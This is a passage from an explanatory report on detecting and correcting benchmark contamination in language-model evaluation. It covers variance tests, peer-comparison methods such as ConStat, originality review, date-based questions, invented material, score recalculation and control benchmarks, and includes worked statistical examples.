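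The reasoning is that a model that trained on an altered copy will sometimes follow the remembered solution and sometimes drift away from it. If it follows the remembered solution in a share π of its answers, the variance is

π × (variance when remembering) + (1 − π) × (variance when drifting) + π(1 − π) × (difference between the two averages)²

The last term raises the variance of a contaminated question and is largest when π is one half. It is zero when π is 1, so by this reasoning a question whose solution the model always recalls could look uncontaminated.

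To evaluate the test, the team had GPT-4o change the names, setting, numbers or narrative order of questions from two benchmarks, one of olympiad mathematics and one of graduate-level questions in many subjects. They finetuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the altered versions. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the test gives a random contaminated question a higher value than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Across 16 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, the AUC was between 0.667 and 0.771, and the test beat all seven existing methods in 15 of them.

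That is an improvement, since several existing methods did no better than guessing, but it is still too inaccurate for judging single questions. If the values for contaminated and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.75, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions catches only about a quarter of the contaminated ones. On a test with 30 contaminated and 70 clean questions, it would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag three or four.

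High variance can also have causes other than contamination. Liang and colleagues note that questions with several valid approaches produce more varied answers, so values from different kinds of task are not directly comparable. A contest problem that a model can solve by either algebra or geometry might therefore look contaminated. The experiments also exposed each model to many altered copies just before the test, and a single forum post among trillions of tokens may have a much weaker effect. Further training can also make contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods and found that reinforcement learning can hide contamination from them.

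Developers can combine such tests with a search of their own data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) removed 20,671 training samples that matched benchmark questions and also probed the trained model for traces of the benchmarks.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid the question of what a model has seen. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its results on a similar set of questions would predict. The procedure has four steps:

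1. Choose a second set of questions that tests the same ability.
2. Run a group of reference models on both sets and fit a curve that predicts the score on the benchmark from the score on the second set.
3. Use the curve to predict the tested model's benchmark score, and subtract this from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random samples of the questions and reference models, to see whether the difference could be chance.

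In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second set, and the curve uses that score to predict 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The curve accounts for differences in difficulty, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do.

The second set of questions determines what the test can find. Reworded versions of the benchmark questions show whether a model depends on the exact wording, and new questions of the same kind show whether it depends on the benchmark's particular problems. A different benchmark for the same ability shows whether the model's skill is limited to one style of question.

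The team checked the method on 61 small models that they had finetuned on benchmark questions or reworded copies. With reworded questions as the second set, the method detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions, it detected 98.4% of all 61, and its estimates of the inflation closely followed the true values (r² = 0.94). On GSM8K, the rewording test did not detect the models trained on reworded copies, as one would expect if their training also raises their scores on other wordings. The comparison with new questions is therefore the relevant one for near-duplicates. Among models in public use, the method found that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by about 8 points.

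However, the result is relative to the reference models. If they have all trained on the same duplicates, the curve includes the shared benefit. The new questions may also repeat older problems themselves. Suppose that a share v of the benchmark questions and a share w of the new ones have equivalents in everyone's training data, and that an equivalent adds d for the tested model and d₀ for the reference models. If the curve only has to correct for a constant difference in difficulty, the estimate is

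(v − w)(d − d₀)

With v = 0.6, w = 0.5, d = 20 points and d₀ = 10 points, the estimate is 1 point, but the benchmark score is 12 points too high. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that they measure contamination only relative to the reference models, and argue that this is enough for choosing between models. However, a relative measure doesn't show how well a model handles problems without familiar equivalents.

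Finetuning on duplicates of MuSR mysteries raised scores just as much on unseen mysteries, so new questions of the same kind would not have exposed the gains. A comparison with a different benchmark might have, but a gap between two benchmarks can have harmless causes. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's small model Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K compared with another mathematics test, MathQA. They suspect that much of this comes from the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires it to choose immediately from given answers.

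## Screening new questions and correcting the scores

Benchmark makers can do more about repetition than outsiders can, because they choose the questions. They can check each question for older versions before any model answers it, or write questions that are unlikely to have older versions. If some repeats get through, they can publish a list so readers can recalculate the scores.

### Reviewing questions for originality

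Some benchmark makers now describe how they check that a problem is new. *AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents 50 problems at least as hard as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), all written by people with competition experience. At least three experts reviewed each problem blind and reported whether they had seen a very similar one in a past contest. The team also searched the web and checked the problems for 10-gram overlap with existing test sets.

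The experts can recognise repeats that the 10-gram search misses. One problem is to find the smallest possible sum of 2,024 positive numbers x₁, x₂, … such that xₖ + xₘ ≥ km for any two different positions k and m. The first two numbers add up to at least 1 × 2, the next two to at least 3 × 4, and so on, and these minimums total 1,382,935,444. Setting xₖ = k²/2 − 1/4 meets the condition and reaches that total, so it is the smallest possible sum. If an old contest had included the same problem with 100 numbers, the answer would be different but the method would be the same. The 10-gram search could miss the repeat if the wording had changed, but anyone who had solved the old problem would probably recognise the new one at once.

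Reviewers can recognise a repeated problem only if they have seen an older version of it. If each of three reviewers independently had a 40% chance of knowing a particular older version, all three would miss it 22% of the time. Real reviewers may well do worse, because people with the same background have read the same books and may all have missed the same obscure forum page.

This kind of review takes at least four experts per problem, including the author. Expert questions are expensive even without this review. Balunovic and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors, or $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. Some makers also keep their questions private, which helps keep them out of later training data but doesn't remove older versions that are already there.

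Contest organisers could check a new problem against older ones with less effort, and while they can still change it. Deng and colleagues released their duplicate retriever so that organisers can run it on their own computers, since sending an unpublished problem to an outside service could leak it. The search takes little work, but someone who knows the subject has to read the results.

Recording where each question came from takes even less work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a set of olympiad tests called IMO-Bench, gives the origins of its 30 advanced proof problems. IMO medallists wrote 18 new ones, six are altered versions of IMO 2024 problems, and six come directly from the 2025 USA olympiad. A reader can therefore score the new problems separately.

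*ComBench* (2026), a set of 100 combinatorics problems, documents its overlap with IMO-Bench. Its makers compared the contest, year and problem number, searched for similar statements, and read the closest matches. They counted exact matches and substantially modified versions, but not problems that only share a theme. The check covers only IMO-Bench, so a problem with no match there may still have one elsewhere.

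### Questions whose answers have changed

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, criticise live benchmarks because a newly published question can still ask for old knowledge. They build their questions from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff:

1. Take facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. One example is "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain".
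2. Group the facts that have the same subject and relation, and sort each group by start date.
3. Pick out the facts that replaced a different one after the cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in early 2023, Messi's move to Inter Miami that summer qualifies.
4. Find a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change whose summary names both the subject and the new object.
5. Fill in a question template, such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and give the model the question together with the article.

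Harder versions add as many as seven irrelevant articles or link several facts, for example by asking who coaches Messi's team. In the multiple-choice version, one option is the outdated answer. A model that picks it has probably relied on its memory instead of the article. One model, Mistral Nemo, chose the outdated answer 6.4% of the time at first and 13.3% of the time for later facts.

The main advantage is that the benchmark is cheap to update. Wu's team downloads the latest Wikidata and runs the program again, with no human labour. When people checked a sample, they found about 97% of the answers correct.

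The method works because these facts have dates. Messi did not play for Inter Miami before the summer of 2023, so no earlier text could report that he did. A club may announce a transfer before the contract starts, so a careful tester would leave a margin of a few months. Mathematical facts have no such dates. The answer to the first problem of AIME 2025 was 70 before anyone wrote the problem, and the technique for finding it is much older than any language model. Wu and colleagues avoid code generation for a similar reason, because it is hard to identify all the knowledge a programming task uses.

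The questions are also a poor test of reasoning because the article supplies the answer. GPT-4o already scored at least 92.8% on every multiple-choice version. The test mainly measures whether a model can find a fact in a text and use that fact even when it conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

### Invented material

Benchmark makers can also invent the knowledge that a question requires. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some documents are fictional, such as one describing the legal system of an imaginary country. Others alter real material, such as a scientific definition, and the rest use obscure or very recent sources.

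Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert time, for a total of 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark about everyday situations, needed about 13 hours for each document and its tasks.

To check that models could not rely on what they already knew, Dou's team tested a model on the tasks without the documents, and it solved less than 1%. This shows that the tasks require the documents, but not that they require unfamiliar reasoning. A standard algebra problem would also be unsolvable without its numbers. One task about a charged particle uses classical electrodynamics, which physics textbooks explain. Applying the invented laws of an imaginary country may likewise require only ordinary legal reasoning.

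Invented material also changes what the test measures. The best of the first ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that 55.4% of the 31,592 marking criteria test whether an answer follows a rule in the document, such as using an exact label for a missing entry in a log. Only 22.6% test whether the answer's content is right, and the remaining 22% were unclear. In their own run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but fully passed only 22.6% of the tasks. So the low scores largely reflect how hard it is to follow every rule in a long document. That ability is useful, but it is quite different from solving a new contest problem.

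### Altered versions of old problems

Altering an old problem takes much less work than writing a new one, and a language model can do much of it. Balunovic and colleagues object that the altered problem still requires the old pattern of reasoning. They are clearly right when only the names or numbers change, as with the AIME problem about bases and the questions like it.

The objection is weaker when the old solution fails on the changed problem, as with the programming problems that Song and colleagues altered. But then the test makers need a new solution, strict tests and some evidence of how hard the new problem is, so they lose most of what they saved by starting from an old problem.

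Altered versions can still help show whether a model depends on the exact questions. In April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a web page that summarises part of it, the training data contained most of the questions in CharXiv, a test about charts in research papers. Anthropic made altered versions of 100 questions, and every model scored slightly higher on these than on the originals. Anthropic left out the results of another test, MMMU-Pro, because equivalent versions were too hard to make.

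The CharXiv result suggests that the models were not simply reciting answers, provided the altered questions were no easier. It does not show that they would do as well on questions that need a different method, because learning from near-duplicates of the originals could help a model just as much on altered versions that keep the method.

### Recalculating scores after the test

Some developers already remove suspicious questions after a test and recalculate the score. The usual example is SWE-bench, a family of tests in which a model repairs faults in real open-source software. The original repairs are public, so models may have trained on them. *swe bench*, another page of the same web summary, describes how Anthropic had a language model estimate the probability that each repair came from memory. If the estimate for any model's repair was above a chosen threshold, Anthropic dropped that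 question for all models and recalculated the scores. It repeated this for a range of thresholds, and Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead at every one.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) has a similar check for tasks in which models reorganise existing code. Experts wrote new instructions, but the reference solutions are in public code. The paper reports that the models' answers resembled those solutions much less than memorised copies would, but accepts that this does not rule out contamination.

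These checks are biased because they select questions by looking at a model's answers. A repair that closely matches the official one is very likely to be correct, so removing such questions lowers the model's score even if it worked out every repair itself. The checks also miss near-duplicate questions whose solutions are written differently.

Benchmark makers can reduce both problems by marking repeated questions before they see any answers, using only the questions and the older material. Deng and colleagues propose that benchmarks group or filter their problems by similarity to past ones. The makers could also publish each question's closest predecessor with its date, its similarity score and an expert's verdict. Readers need the date because a predecessor could have helped a model only if it appeared before that model's cutoff. At three minutes per candidate, an expert would need 50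 hours to read ten candidates for each of 100 questions.

#### An invented example

Suppose a test has 100 new questions, and a search and expert review flag 30 as near-duplicates of older ones. A model solves 27 of the flagged questions and 42 of the other 70, so it scores 69% overall and 60% on the unflagged questions. The 9-point difference is not necessarily the effect of repetition.

However, the flagged questions are mostly easy:

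| Questions | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Hard | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| All | 27 of 30 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

Easy questions make up half of the full test but only 37% of the unflagged part. To compare like with like, give the easy and hard unflagged questions equal weight:

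0.5 × 92.3% + 0.5 × 40.9% = 66.6%

So difficulty accounts for 6.6 of the 9 points, and repetition for at most 2.4. If the model had done only as well on the flagged questions as on unflagged ones of the same difficulty, it would have solved 24.6 flagged questions instead of 27.

Even the 2.4 points are uncertain. The standard error of the reweighted score is

√(0.5² × p₁(1 − p₁)/26 + 0.5² × p₂(1 − p₂)/44)

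where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of easy and hard unflagged questions that the model solved. This comes to 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 58% to 75%. The same kind of calculation puts the 2.4-point difference anywhere between about −2 and 6 points, so repetition may have had no effect at all.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the six hard flagged questions, of which the model solved four. A Wilson interval for its success rate on them runs from 30% to 90%. If it had solved three, the difference would have been 1.4 points. Splitting the questions into five similarity bands and three difficulty levels would make the estimates even less certain, because the groups would average fewer than seven questions each.

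Asking each question several times does not solve the problem. MathArena collects four answers to each question, and Balunovic's team estimates the variance of a score p as p(1 − p)/N, where N is the total number of answers. Four answers to one question give less information than answers to four different questions, so the formula can understate the standard error by up to half when the score is used to predict performance on new questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

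The search will also have missed some duplicates. Suppose it missed older versions of six of the 44 hard unflagged questions, and the model solved four of those six. The model then solved only 14 of the other 38, or 36.8%. The reweighted score falls to 64.6%, and its difference from the overall score rises from 2.4 to 4.4 points. Wrongly flagged questions harm the reweighted score less, because they mainly reduce the number of questions used to calculate it.

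With only two difficulty levels, part of the 2.4 points may still reflect difficulty, and human solve rates would allow a closer match.

### Adding a control benchmark

A search can miss duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't depend on finding them. Testers should also report results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a new version of a model improves on the main test but not on the control, its developers may have trained it on material close to the main test.

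For example, suppose that a new version rises from 60% to 75% on one set of contest problems and from 55% to 56% on a second set, used as a control. The improvement looks specific to the first set. But if the control has 200 questions, each score on it has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two control scores are independent, the true improvement on the control could be as much as 11 points. Comparing the two versions question by question would usually narrow this range.

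The control is hard to choose. If it differs too much from the main test, as science questions do from logic puzzles, its score may not rise even when the model improves. But practice on near-duplicates of the main test may also raise scores on a control that is too similar, which would hide the problem. Practice on reworded MBPP exercises, for instance, raised scores on HumanEval too. Before relying on a control, testers could check that models of clearly different ability score differently on it, and also search for duplicates of its questions.

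Running a second benchmark costs about as much as running the first. The comparison also needs an earlier version of the model, which outsiders may not have. A single pair of scores is weak evidence, because one test may be harder than the other.

### The case for keeping familiar problems

Removing every familiar problem would leave a test unlike the work people want models to do. Programmers and accountants spend much of their time on variations of tasks somebody has done before, and a model that handles these well is useful. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers choose questions that represent the whole range of the task, and *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends tasks that resemble real use. Bean's team gives the AIME as an example of a skewed sample. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to handle without a calculator, and success on these does not predict success with larger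 numbers. Filtering out familiar problems skews the sample in another way, which in the invented example would cut the share of easy questions from 50% to 37%.

Makers can answer this objection by reporting both scores. The overall score describes performance on the test as it stands, and the reweighted score estimates performance on unfamiliar questions of the same average difficulty. Nobody has to delete anything, and readers can combine the results to suit their own purpose. If easy and hard questions count equally, the model in the example solves about 81% of familiar questions and 67% of unfamiliar ones. For work that is 80% familiar, the estimate would be

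0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 67% = 78%

This estimate depends heavily on the six hard flagged questions, and it assumes that familiar contest problems are a good guide to familiar tasks at work. Most readers also won't make the effort to work it out. Leaderboards usually rank models by a single number, so before benchmark makers see the results, they should decide which score to put first.
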